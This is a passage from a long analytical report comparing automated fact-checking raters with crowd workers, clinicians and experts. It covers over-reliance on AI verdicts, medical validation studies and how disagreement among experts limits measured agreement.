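|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the rater | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Workers who saw the verdicts did very well when the rater was right and worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning that people gave up correct judgments they would have reached on their own. It occurred even when workers saw the rater's confidence along with its full output, and also when they saw only its overall verdict and confidence.

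A worker who always accepted the rater's verdict would be right on only 60.5% of these sentences, compared with 67.3% for the average unaided worker. Even so, accepting a verdict can seem sensible to an unsure worker who sees that the rater's confidence is 60%. The routing rule makes the problem worse because it sends people the sentences on which the rater's verdicts are least reliable.

Quotes are safer because they can be useful even when the rater draws the wrong conclusion from them. In the strawberry example, the rater found a quote that cast doubt on its verdict but did not apply it to the claim it affected. A worker who saw the quotes without the verdict might have given that quote more weight.

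Workers over-relied on the rater despite repeated warnings that its output could be misleading. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of workers who got at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the rater's verdicts still did much worse than unaided workers when the rater was wrong. Showing workers an argument for each verdict avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. This version had twice as much text as the next longest, and workers may have ignored it.

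The benefit of the quotes is less certain than that of routing. With nine comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. Jain and colleagues then ran a larger test of the quotes, with 264 workers. The majority label was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. However, people who had taken part before could join this test, and the researchers compared its result with the 89.3% from the first round, when workers had less practice.

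### How strong an opponent is the crowd?

A third round of ratings shows how much practice mattered. It drew on the same pool of workers, who had by then done more fact-checking, including tasks for other teams. Some may even have seen the same sentences before. Without any help, they came much closer to the rater's 87.7%:

| Source of the label | Accuracy | Rater's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, first round | 75.1% | 12.6 points |
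| Majority, first round | 80.6% or 84.7% | 7.1 or 3.0 points |
| One worker, third round | 82.7% | 5.0 points |
| Majority, third round | 85.8% | 1.9 points |

A developer could therefore report that the same rater leads crowd workers by nearly 13 points or by less than 2 on the same sentences. The claim that a rater "beats crowd workers" means little unless readers know how many workers produced each label and how experienced they were with the task.

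With these practised workers, the routing rule reached 90.3% at the original threshold. This gives some reassurance about how Jain and colleagues chose the threshold, although only the human ratings were new, and the sentences and the rater's verdicts were the same as before. The combined system reached 90.5% with quotes, which no longer made a significant difference, so practice may explain much of the earlier rise to 91.3%. The full output, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered overall individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

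Practice seems to have affected workers' accuracy more than pay did. Among unaided workers, accuracy on the doubtful sentences was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. In this study, at least, paying workers more for accurate answers did not make them much better fact-checkers, which bears on Gary Marcus's suggestion that SAFE might have beaten only underpaid crowd workers.

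Combining more votes also has limits. If five workers were each right 75.1% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, which would beat the rater. The real majority was well below 90% accurate, even with slightly more votes per sentence, so workers must tend to make mistakes on the same sentences, perhaps because the correct evidence is hard to find or a misleading page ranks high in the search results.

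### Newer models on tasks chosen to be hard

The rater in these experiments ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long surpassed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two more recent models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from 416 Prolific workers and used the most common of three people's answers for each item. Rishub Jain, joint first author of the DeepMind study, led the project.

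People were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they were often wrong on different items. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

The 12.7% is not an estimate of how often crowd workers would correct a rater on ordinary claims. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks that left room for both people and models to contribute, so they required a screening model to score below 70% on each dataset. They considered more than forty datasets and rejected them most often because models already did too well on them. Six of the eight remaining datasets have little to do with checking facts. In one, people judge whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, and in another, whether a household robot should refuse a task.

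The two factual datasets are more relevant. FACTS consists of questions that require a web search. In one, people must identify a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer, neither of whom is named. This differs from a rater's task because people must find an answer rather than judge one. CulturalBench is closer to a rater's task, since people mark each of four proposed answers to a question about cultural knowledge as true or false.

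| Source of the answer | FACTS (240 items) | CulturalBench (1,227 items) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| Three people, most common answer | 80.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.2% | 67.0% |

Sonnet and Gemini, both of which could search the web, were much more accurate than a single person on CulturalBench, but three people together beat Gemini and came within two points of Sonnet. On FACTS, three people nearly matched Sonnet but were far less accurate than Gemini. Whether the automated system or the crowd was more accurate therefore depended on the model, the dataset and the number of people answering.

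The human scores are also uncertain, because nobody knows how the workers found their answers. The instructions Shi and colleagues checked for these datasets did not say whether workers could search the web, and there is no record of how many did. Some may have asked a chatbot, in which case part of the "human" score reflects another AI model's accuracy.

Small choices in handling the data also changed the crowd's score. In an early version of the analysis, leftover ratings gave unaided workers about seven votes per FACTS question, compared with about three for workers with AI assistance. The larger panels were more accurate, which made the assistance look worse than it was. On CulturalBench, software that expected a strict answer format discarded a quarter of the unaided workers' ratings, including clear answers such as "1. TRUE". Shi and colleagues found and corrected both problems, but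 readers of a less careful study could not detect such errors.

### Which claims did people get right?

On CulturalBench, people were right where a model was wrong mainly when the model had marked too many answers true. When Sonnet marked more than one of the four answers true, only the people were right on 96 items and only Sonnet was right on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, only Sonnet was right on 133 items and only the people were right on 20. Gemini showed the same pattern. People may be better at rejecting plausible but false answers, or they may have treated the items as ordinary multiple-choice questions. About 93% of the items have exactly one true answer, so a worker who assumed there was only one would usually avoid the models' mistake without knowing more than the models.

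A model's uncertainty was a useful guide on this dataset, as it had been for Jain and colleagues. The researchers asked each model every question five times. On CulturalBench items where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, only people were right 33 times and only Sonnet was right 17 times. But on a set of reasoning puzzles, only Sonnet was right in 17 of these uncertain cases and only people were right in 11. Low confidence shows that a question is hard for the model, but it may be even harder for people.

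This helps explain why routing did so poorly across the whole collection. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of model with people. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the model or the people alone, whichever was more accurate. Some rules hardly used people. One sent them only 54 of 3,163 test items when Gemini was the model, and another sent none.

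Results on the factual datasets were better. A simple rule compared agreement among the three people with agreement among the model's five attempts, then took the answer from whichever side agreed more. It needs no tuned threshold, so it avoids the weakness in Jain and colleagues' test. With Sonnet, it raised accuracy from 81.2% to 85.8% on FACTS and from 72.8% to 74.2% on CulturalBench. With Gemini, it added only 0.4 points on FACTS and did slightly worse than people alone on CulturalBench.

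These gains suggest that routing can help on factual questions, but they are not a strong reason to pay people to answer them. On FACTS, Sonnet and three people together were less accurate than Gemini alone, so switching models would have helped more than adding the crowd. The better argument for using people is that, across all eight datasets, their errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other.

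Workers often lost this advantage when they had AI assistance. In one condition, they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation, in random order and without confidence scores. On items that Sonnet got wrong in the main comparison, the accuracy of the three-person answer fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On FACTS, overall accuracy fell by 26.3 points. The version of Sonnet that produced the candidates could not search the web, so it often gave workers only wrong answers to questions they could have looked up. Shi and colleagues cannot confirm that they assigned workers to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the drop. Still, a drop this large is hard to explain unless workers relied too heavily on the candidates, and it fits the earlier finding that workers do better with evidence than with conclusions.

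### Errors hidden in long answers

When crowd workers judge a whole answer rather than a single sentence, they can easily miss one false detail among many true ones. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with 100 pairs of answers. A small OpenAI model wrote two answers to each question, usually five or eight sentences long. The researchers then planted one to three errors in one of them, such as a wrong name, number or date. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, one answer says the tower has eight storeys and the other says nine.

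This design largely avoids unreliable reference labels because the researchers knew which answer they had damaged. They also corrected obvious errors in the other answer, although some may have remained.

Three non-expert annotators chose the undamaged answer 76.8% of the time when they expressed a preference. They called 18% of pairs a tie, and the 76.8% leaves these out. If each tie had been a coin toss, their score would have been about 72%. The automated judges had to choose, and their results depended heavily on their instructions:

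| Automated judge (GPT-4o) | Without fact-checking tool | With fact-checking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request to pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |

The tool is an adapted version of SAFE. GPT-4o agreed with the reference labels more often than the annotators did when it used the tool, but much less often than they did when it was given only a simple request. Detailed instructions, which included writing its own answer for comparison, closed most of the gap without any search. Access to web search and code execution did not noticeably help on its own, because GPT-4o also needed the tool's fixed sequence of steps.

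The automated judge's lead over the non-expert annotators is too small to be certain. With 100 pairs, its score of 81% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%, which includes the annotators' 76.8%. The test shows that an automated judge can be clearly worse or slightly better than non-experts depending on its set-up, so a result for one configuration is weak evidence about another.

An answer's tone can also mislead people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), cited by Findeis and colleagues, found that an answer's assertiveness skews how many factual errors annotators think it contains. This probably explains few of the mistakes in the planted-error test, because the same model wrote both answers and the researchers tried to keep the style unchanged. It could matter more when a developer uses crowd workers to compare models that differ in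 tone, since a more assertive model might score higher on factuality than it should. Automated judges have similar biases, including toward longer answers and text that resembles their own.

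## How closely do automated raters match clinicians and professional fact-checkers?

Medicine has the most direct comparisons between automated raters and experts. On narrow questions, such as whether a patient's notes support a statement, automated raters agree with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with one another. They do worse at judging whether an answer leaves something out, how much harm it could do, or which of two texts is better. The evidence on professional fact-checkers is harder to interpret because a rater may be able to look up the fact-checkers' verdict.

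### Checking hospital summaries against patient records

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they had one account of the hospital stay written by a doctor and another written from the notes by the model Llama 3.1 70B. They split both accounts into sentences and also into smaller claims, which gave 13,290 statements in all.

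The rater VeriFact searches the patient's notes for up to 50 facts relevant to a statement. It then uses Llama 3.1 to judge whether these facts support the statement, fail to support it, or do not address it. One AI-written summary claimed that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they had intubated him for procedures, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported".

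Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the labelling took 1,618 hours in total. The clinicians in the group came from several specialties and had practised for five years on average. The majority label served as the reference, and additional physicians settled the 478 statements that received three different labels.

| Text checked | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
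|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| AI-written, claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| Doctor-written, claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |

VeriFact leads the clinicians by 8 points on AI-written sentences and is level with them on AI-written claims. The paper's abstract suggests that VeriFact "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check text against a record, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on claims.

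Even VeriFact's 8-point lead is misleading, because a majority label is steadier than one clinician's label and so easier to match. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If pairs disagree on 15.3% of sentences, the clinicians must split on about 23% of them (15.3% × 3/2), with a third of the clinicians in the minority. The average clinician therefore matches the majority on about 92% of sentences, almost the same as VeriFact. For AI-written claims, the same calculation gives about 94% for the clinicians, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. These figures somewhat overstate the clinicians' agreement, since each one's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, the data suggest much more strongly that VeriFact is about as good as a clinician on sentences than that it is superior.

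Chung and colleagues also tried 72 combinations of settings on these statements and reported the best results, so performance on new records might be slightly lower. The number of facts VeriFact retrieved mattered most. In one of the best configurations, with the two negative labels merged, agreement on AI-written sentences rose from 74% with five facts to 93% with fifty. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later published version of Chung and colleagues' study gives 93.2% as VeriFact's best agreement.

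VeriFact did much worse on text written by doctors, partly because the doctors had information that was missing from the notes. MIMIC-III consists mainly of intensive-care notes and test reports, while the doctors had also seen notes from other wards and talked to patients. Clinicians often labelled statements based on this extra information "not addressed", while VeriFact tended to label them "not supported". Merging the two labels raised VeriFact's agreement with clinicians on doctor-written text to about 79%.

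The clinicians also had trouble with these labels. The agreement figures imply that all three chose "not supported" for fewer than one in ten of the 3,402 statements that at least one of them marked that way. The high overall agreement on AI-written text therefore comes mostly from statements that the notes plainly support, so it is weak evidence of how well clinicians or VeriFact find errors.

### Seven physicians and a jury of models

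*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by scoring individual physicians, as well as the automated rater, against a physician majority. Senior physicians chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, for example that the patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. Two AI systems each wrote discharge summaries for all 30 patients. Seven attending physicians (fully qualified doctors responsible for patients' care) then judged whether each summary included the three facts, making 180 judgments each.

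The automated rater was a "jury" of ten language models that decided by majority vote. On summaries from the system built on GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81, while individual physicians averaged 0.67 when each was compared with the majority of the other six. On summaries from the system built on DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than the physicians' average.

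The researchers decided in advance to call the jury "non-inferior" if its kappa was no more than 0.10 below a single physician's. For the GPT-4o summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.01 below the physician's kappa to 0.29 above it, well within the margin. For the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, it runs from 0.11 below to 0.15 above. Because that interval extends past the margin, it is inconsistent with the reported p-value of less than 0.001, and the case for non-inferiority is much weaker.

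The jury's task was also easier than most fact-checking because it only had to find a stated fact in a short summary, without searching a record or deciding whether the fact was true. The physicians had already done the harder work of choosing which facts mattered, although a language model could suggest candidates.

### Accuracy and completeness in answers to patients

The same rater can match doctors on accuracy and fall behind them on completeness. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, had four language models answer 400 questions about eye conditions taken from YouTube comments. Two other models rated each answer against a reference answer by an ophthalmologist, and a third broke ties. To validate this rater, a senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident, a doctor still training in the specialty, independently rated 640 of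 the answers:

| Criterion | Rater and senior specialist (kappa) | Rater and resident (kappa) | Specialist and resident (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

An answer counted as accurate if it contained no clinically incorrect information and did not contradict the reference answer, even if it omitted details. It counted as complete if it addressed all the medical questions in the comment, so the raters first had to decide what the person was asking. The doctors agreed with each other less often on completeness than on accuracy, and the automated rater agreed with either doctor on completeness even less often.

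The senior ophthalmologist also wrote the reference answers, so the rater had a guide to his opinions when it judged accuracy. This may explain part of the close agreement between him and the rater, but probably not all of it, because the rater agreed with the resident more often than the two doctors agreed with each other.

Despite its high kappa in this sample, the rater could have missed most of the errors in the full set. It flagged only about 296 of the 6,400 answers as inaccurate, but Bulla and colleagues deliberately filled nearly half of the validation sample with flagged answers. The rater and the specialist disagreed on about 67 of the 640 answers. If half of these were errors the rater missed, the specialist rejected about a tenth of the sampled answers that the rater had accepted. At that rate, the rater would have accepted around 600 inaccurate answers in the full set, twice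 as many as it flagged. The number could be much lower if most disagreements were false alarms or if the accepted answers in the sample were unusually difficult. But the validation leaves considerable doubt about the study's finding that the best models were more than 98% accurate.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used 1,285 real exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Three physicians, including a board-certified plastic surgeon, served as the human raters. Two of them classified each exchange independently and settled differences by discussion, with the third joining when necessary. The automated rater followed the same rules, deciding first whether the question was within the assistant's remit and then whether the assistant had handled it properly.

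The rater agreed with the physicians' consensus on 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.85. It closely reproduced the consensus, but we can't tell from these figures whether an individual physician would have done so equally well. The researchers say the result does not establish equivalence with physicians.

When the labels were reduced to "correct" and "incorrect", the rater caught 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered incorrect and missed the other 35. It also rejected 50 responses that the physicians accepted. These errors partly cancelled out, so the rater's estimate of the assistant's accuracy, 71.1%, was close to the physicians' 72.2%. A hospital could therefore use the rater to track the assistant's average accuracy, but would miss about one in ten incorrect responses if it relied on the rater to find them.

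In half of the 50 false alarms, the rater objected that a relevant response was incomplete or not specific enough. The rater and the doctors also disagreed about what counts as complete in the ophthalmology result. "Incorrect" in this study covers omissions and poor advice on when to seek help as well as factual errors, so the 93.1% figure doesn't measure factual judgment alone. The rater and the assistant also ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and drew on some of the same clinical material, which could have led them to make the same mistakes.

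Another study found a similar divide between factual content and omissions. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open models rated 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The reference for each answer was the median of three experts' labels. The models' average accuracy was 97.6% on whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, 68.2% on missing content and 70.0% on the extent of possible harm. The first figure needs some caution because very few answers contradicted the consensus, so a model could score well by rarely flagging a contradiction. The researchers therefore wrote 35 plausible answers that did contradict it, and the models caught almost all of them.

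In a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, which Collaco and colleagues cite, clinicians and several models rated answers to questions from community health workers. The best model matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. Performance also varied by model and language.

### Marking answers against a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a benchmark of health conversations. Physicians write criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, and a grader built on GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each one. The criteria can cover completeness and communication as well as factual accuracy. The grader may not need medical knowledge to check whether an answer mentions a particular warning sign, because a physician has already decided that it should.

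*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports that the HealthBench grader had a macro-F1 between 0.56 and 0.73 when validated against physicians. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both labels count equally. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the grader is right when it gives that label) and recall (how many of the cases with that label it finds). If 90% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

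In a new test in the same paper, the grader scored much higher. Two board-certified physicians labeled 197 items, with a kappa of 0.90, and a third settled their disagreements. The grader matched the final label on 95.9% of the items. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because accuracy and macro-F1 measure different things. A grader will also look better on clear criteria than on ones physicians dispute, and here the physicians agreed unusually often and the researchers had discarded five items whose criteria conflicted.

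In its other tasks, agreement depended on what the rater was asked to judge. An automated rater for privacy violations agreed with two physicians' consensus on 93.0% of 200 responses, though the physicians had disagreed with each other on only four. A rater for hallucinations, the task closest to checking facts, was right on 81.9%. The choice of model made a large difference for hallucinations, where a rater built on a GPT model had a kappa of 0.64 with physicians and one built on a Claude model had 0.37.

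In a test on 411 criteria for cancer care, *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* reports a macro-F1 of 0.601 for DeepSeek-R1, close to the average of 0.625 for oncology specialists compared with one another. However, the specialists' agreement with one another was itself low. Scores for physicians from different hospitals varied by up to 0.078, more than three times the gap between the model and the average physician.

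### Where agreement breaks down

Most studies test a rater in a single format, so it is hard to tell whether good results would carry over to another. Pakull and colleagues tested six open models on German medical texts in three formats: scoring a summary from 1 to 5, choosing between two summaries, and deciding whether a passage contains an error. Each dataset had its own panel of experts from the relevant specialties.

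The scoring test included 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, each rated by three or four clinicians. On average across the criteria, every automated rater's scores were further from the experts' median than the experts' own scores typically were. The researchers examined one of the best-aligned raters, gpt-oss-120b with example judgments, in more detail. It scored these summaries an average of 0.66 points higher for accuracy than the experts did. On summaries of nursing notes, its accuracy scores were 0.56 points too high.

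Raters did better on accuracy in the ophthalmology study, where the task may have been easier. The rater only had to decide whether an answer contained any incorrect information, and it had a specialist's answer for comparison. To score a summary's accuracy out of 5, a rater must find the errors, judge how serious they are and combine them into one score. The models also differed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the rating format.

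The comparison of summaries produced the weakest agreement. Four clinicians compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by an AI model, on five criteria. They preferred the human version in 84.6% of comparisons, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 66.3%. Replacing the clinicians with this rater would have changed 41.7% of the outcomes. Reversing the order of the two summaries changed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the model. All six models switched to the AI-written version more often than to the human one.

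The error-detection test used 710 passages from AI-written letters that explained treatment recommendations to cancer patients. Two oncologists reviewed the passages, and a passage counted as containing an error if either of them found a major or critical one. The automated raters found between 13% and 90% of the passages with errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The rater that found 90% also raised many false alarms. A version of the same model with extended reasoning raised fewer but found only 62%. An oncologist working alone would also have missed any errors that only the other one noticed, so these figures don't show how close the best rater came to a single expert.

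Pakull and colleagues conclude that automated raters differ most from experts when the experts are unanimous. This would be especially worrying because those should be the clearest cases, but the evidence is mixed. The conclusion rests on a measure that compares the spread of the rater's scores with the spread of the experts' scores, and any difference counts for more in that measure when all the experts gave the same score. But the raters' average distance from the experts' median score fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose.

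The study's broader warning is more convincing. Detailed written rules made every model's 1-to-5 scores agree less with the experts', and no style of instruction improved any model's results in all three formats. Newer or larger models might do better. The study tested only models that a hospital could run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies.

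### Published fact-checks as an answer key

Results from clinicians don't transfer easily to professional fact-checkers, who often investigate public claims without a patient record or agreed guideline. The closest evidence on fact-checkers comes from Jain and colleagues, whose rater matched the majority label of three annotators trained in fact verification on 87.7% of sentences. The annotators labelled the sentences for the study, so their verdicts were not already online, but they may not be comparable to journalists who check claims for a living.

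A cheaper way to compare a rater with professionals is to score it against verdicts they have already published. Organisations such as PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, have published many of these, with explanations. But a rater with web search can often find the fact-checker's article by searching for the claim. If it repeats the verdict, the match doesn't show that it could have investigated the claim itself. A rater without web search can have the same advantage if the article was in its training data.

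The effect on the score can be large. Suppose that a rater always repeats a verdict it has seen, that it has seen the verdicts for a share *L* of the claims, and that its accuracy on the others is *a*:

measured accuracy = *L* + (1 − *L*) × *a*

If the measured accuracy is 90% and the rater has seen half of the verdicts and gets all of those right, it was right on 80% of the other claims. If it has seen three-quarters, it was right on only 60%. Without an estimate of *L*, the share of verdicts it has seen, a 90% match could come from an excellent fact-checker or a mediocre one.

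Researchers can reduce the problem by using only claims that fact-checkers assessed after the model's training data ended. They also need to do more than block the fact-checkers' own sites from the search, because newspapers and social media posts repeat the verdicts. A stricter test would allow only pages from before the fact-check appeared. This could put the rater at a disadvantage if the fact-checker had telephoned witnesses or obtained documents that were not online, but any success would reflect the rater's own work. Comparing the rater's accuracy on claims from before and after its training data ended would give some indication of how much it had memorised, if the claims were equally difficult.

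Other features of published verdicts can distort the score even without leakage. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that seem doubtful, so a rater that calls nearly everything false may match them often. Many also use graded verdicts such as "half true", and the score depends on how researchers convert these into "true" and "false". A published verdict is usually one organisation's judgment, so matching it doesn't show whether a second fact-checker would have agreed.

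The medical studies avoid most of these problems because clinicians labelled new material for them. Scores from testing current raters on published verdicts are weak evidence that the raters match professional fact-checkers unless the test controls for leakage.

### How many experts stand behind the figures?

Agreement with "clinicians" or "physicians" often means agreement with two or three people. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* relies on a single physician to validate an automated rater of diagnoses, for example. The table shows how many experts judged each item in some of the medical comparisons:

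| Study | What the rater judged | Items | Experts per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Whether a patient's notes support a statement | 13,290 | 3, from a group of 25 |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Whether a summary includes a key fact | 180 | 7 |
| Bulla and colleagues | Accuracy, empathy and completeness of answers | 640 | 2 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Whether an assistant responded properly | 1,285 | 2, from a group of 3 |
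| Pakull and colleagues, letters only | Whether a passage contains a serious error | 710 | 2 |
| *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* | Whether a diagnosis is correct | 200 | 1 |

A large number of items does not make up for a small number of experts. The rater in the last row agreed with its physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 93% to 98%, but it accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. A different physician might have disagreed with the rater more often. In the ophthalmology study, the specialist and the resident gave different accuracy ratings to 16% of the answers they both rated.

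The experts have also often worked on the research itself. All the clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact co-wrote the paper, although they did not know whether a person or an AI model had written the text. The senior ophthalmologist who validated the rater in Bulla and colleagues' study led the research and wrote the reference answers. Such experts may understand the criteria unusually well, which would make their labels more consistent. They may also interpret the criteria the same way as the people who wrote the rater's instructions, in which case outside experts would probably agree with the rater less often.

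Raters come closest to these small groups of experts when everyone answers a narrow question from the same evidence. Even within one task, though, agreement can drop sharply, as in an experiment by Brake and Schaaf that Genovese and colleagues describe. Three medical experts, two other reviewers and an older model, Llama 2, checked 40 AI-written clinical notes for contradictions. The model's kappa was 1.00 for contradictions about the patient's gender, 0.79 for age and 0.32 for parts of the body, a weakness that a single figure for all three would have hidden.

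An automated rater can agree with experts as much as they agree with each other, even when neither level of agreement is high. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, a ChatGPT-based examiner and three clinicians marked the consultation skills of an AI doctor. The average kappa was 0.39 between the examiner and a clinician and 0.33 between two clinicians. The examiner performed at expert level by this measure, but a developer would have received substantially different marks depending on which clinician gave them.

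## How does disagreement among experts limit what a rater can score?

A rater that gives the right verdict on a claim will disagree with any expert who gets it wrong. The experts' mistakes therefore cap the score a perfect rater could reach against their labels. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the cap is easy to calculate. If they make the same mistakes, a rater can raise its score by repeating them.

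### The ceiling on agreement with one expert

Suppose that two experts are each right about 80% of claims and that their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A rater that is right on 90% of claims, also with independent mistakes, agrees with either expert on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A perfect rater agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 80% of the time. For a rater with accuracy *r*, the general formula is:

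agreement with one expert = 0.2 + 0.6 × *r*

When the rater's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, its agreement with the expert rises by only six, because each correct label that contradicts the expert's counts as a disagreement. Someone who sees 74% agreement and assumes the expert's labels are correct will conclude that the rater gets 26% of claims wrong, when it gets 10% wrong.

In this model, a rater that agrees with one expert on more than 68% of claims must be more accurate than the other. Agreement between experts is therefore a useful but low benchmark, since a rater can pass it with an accuracy of 81%. No score against a single expert's labels can show that a rater is perfect.

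We can estimate the highest score a rater can reach from how often the experts agree with each other. If the experts are equally accurate and agree on a share *p* of claims, each is right on a share (1 + √(2*p* − 1)) / 2 of them. The two ophthalmologists agreed on 84% of accuracy ratings, which puts each one's accuracy at about 91%. Under these assumptions, even a perfect rater would have disagreed with each of them on about 9% of answers.

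### What a majority label adds

Combining several experts' votes raises the ceiling. The table keeps the same assumptions, with experts who are right 80% of the time:

| Source of the reference label | Labels that are correct | Score of an 80% accurate rater | Score of a 90% accurate rater | Score of a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
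| Majority of five | 94% | 77% | 85% | 94% |

A perfect rater scores 17 points higher than a rater with an expert's accuracy when there are five experts, and 12 points higher when there is only one. The larger panel therefore makes it easier to tell good raters apart, and it also raises everyone's score.

The same model shows how far the mismatched comparison in the VeriFact paper can mislead. A rater exactly as accurate as an expert matches the majority of three experts on 74% of claims. That is 6 points better than the experts' 68% agreement with one another. But it is 10 points worse than the 84% of claims on which each expert matches a majority that includes their own vote. Scoring each expert against the majority of the others, as Grolleau and colleagues did, largely avoids both distortions.

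### Mistakes that experts share

Experts in the same field read the same textbooks and guidelines, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that on one claim in ten, every expert follows the same outdated guideline and gives the wrong verdict. On the other claims, each expert is right 89% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each expert's overall accuracy is then about 80%, and any two experts agree on 82% of claims. If all their mistakes were independent, experts with the same accuracy would agree on only 68%.

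Three raters score very differently against these experts. The first follows the outdated guideline, as the experts do, and is as accurate as an expert on the other claims. The second knows that the guideline has changed but is no more accurate than an expert on the other claims. The third rates every claim correctly.

| Rater | Accuracy | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with majority of five |
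|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the outdated guideline | 80% | 82% | 89% |
| Knows the guideline has changed | 90% | 72% | 79% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% | 89% |

The least accurate rater scores as well as the perfect one when both are scored against the majority label. The rater that corrects the experts' shared mistake scores ten points lower than the one that repeats it. Recruiting more experts doesn't help, because even a thousand experts would all vote the same way on the claims that the guideline affects, and a tenth of the labels would still be wrong.

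A rater that "exceeds expert agreement" is more accurate than the average expert only if it shares no more mistakes with the experts than they share with one another. Developers rarely know whether this is true. A rater trained on one expert's labels, for instance, could easily share more of that expert's mistakes than a colleague would. Falling short of expert agreement is just as hard to interpret, since the second rater falls ten points short even though it is more accurate than any of the experts.

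In 1979, Dawid and Skene published what is now the best-known method for estimating annotators' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each annotator departs from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the annotators who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This works well in the first model above. If two experts agree on 68% of claims and a rater agrees with each of them on 74%, the only accuracies better than chance that fit are 80% for each expert and 90% for the rater.

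However, Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators make independent mistakes once the true label is fixed. If it were applied to the rater and two of the experts who share an outdated guideline that the rater does not follow, it would estimate the experts' accuracy at 90% and the rater's at 78%. The true figures are 80% and 90%, so the method would wrongly rank the rater below the experts. This error can't be detected from the agreement rates alone, because the wrong estimates fit them perfectly.

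### Why experts disagree

The arithmetic treats every disagreement as a mistake by someone, but experts can disagree for other reasons. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between disagreement caused by lapses of attention, by real differences in how people interpret a task, and by having to pick one label when they consider several reasonable. In fact-checking, experts may also have found different evidence.

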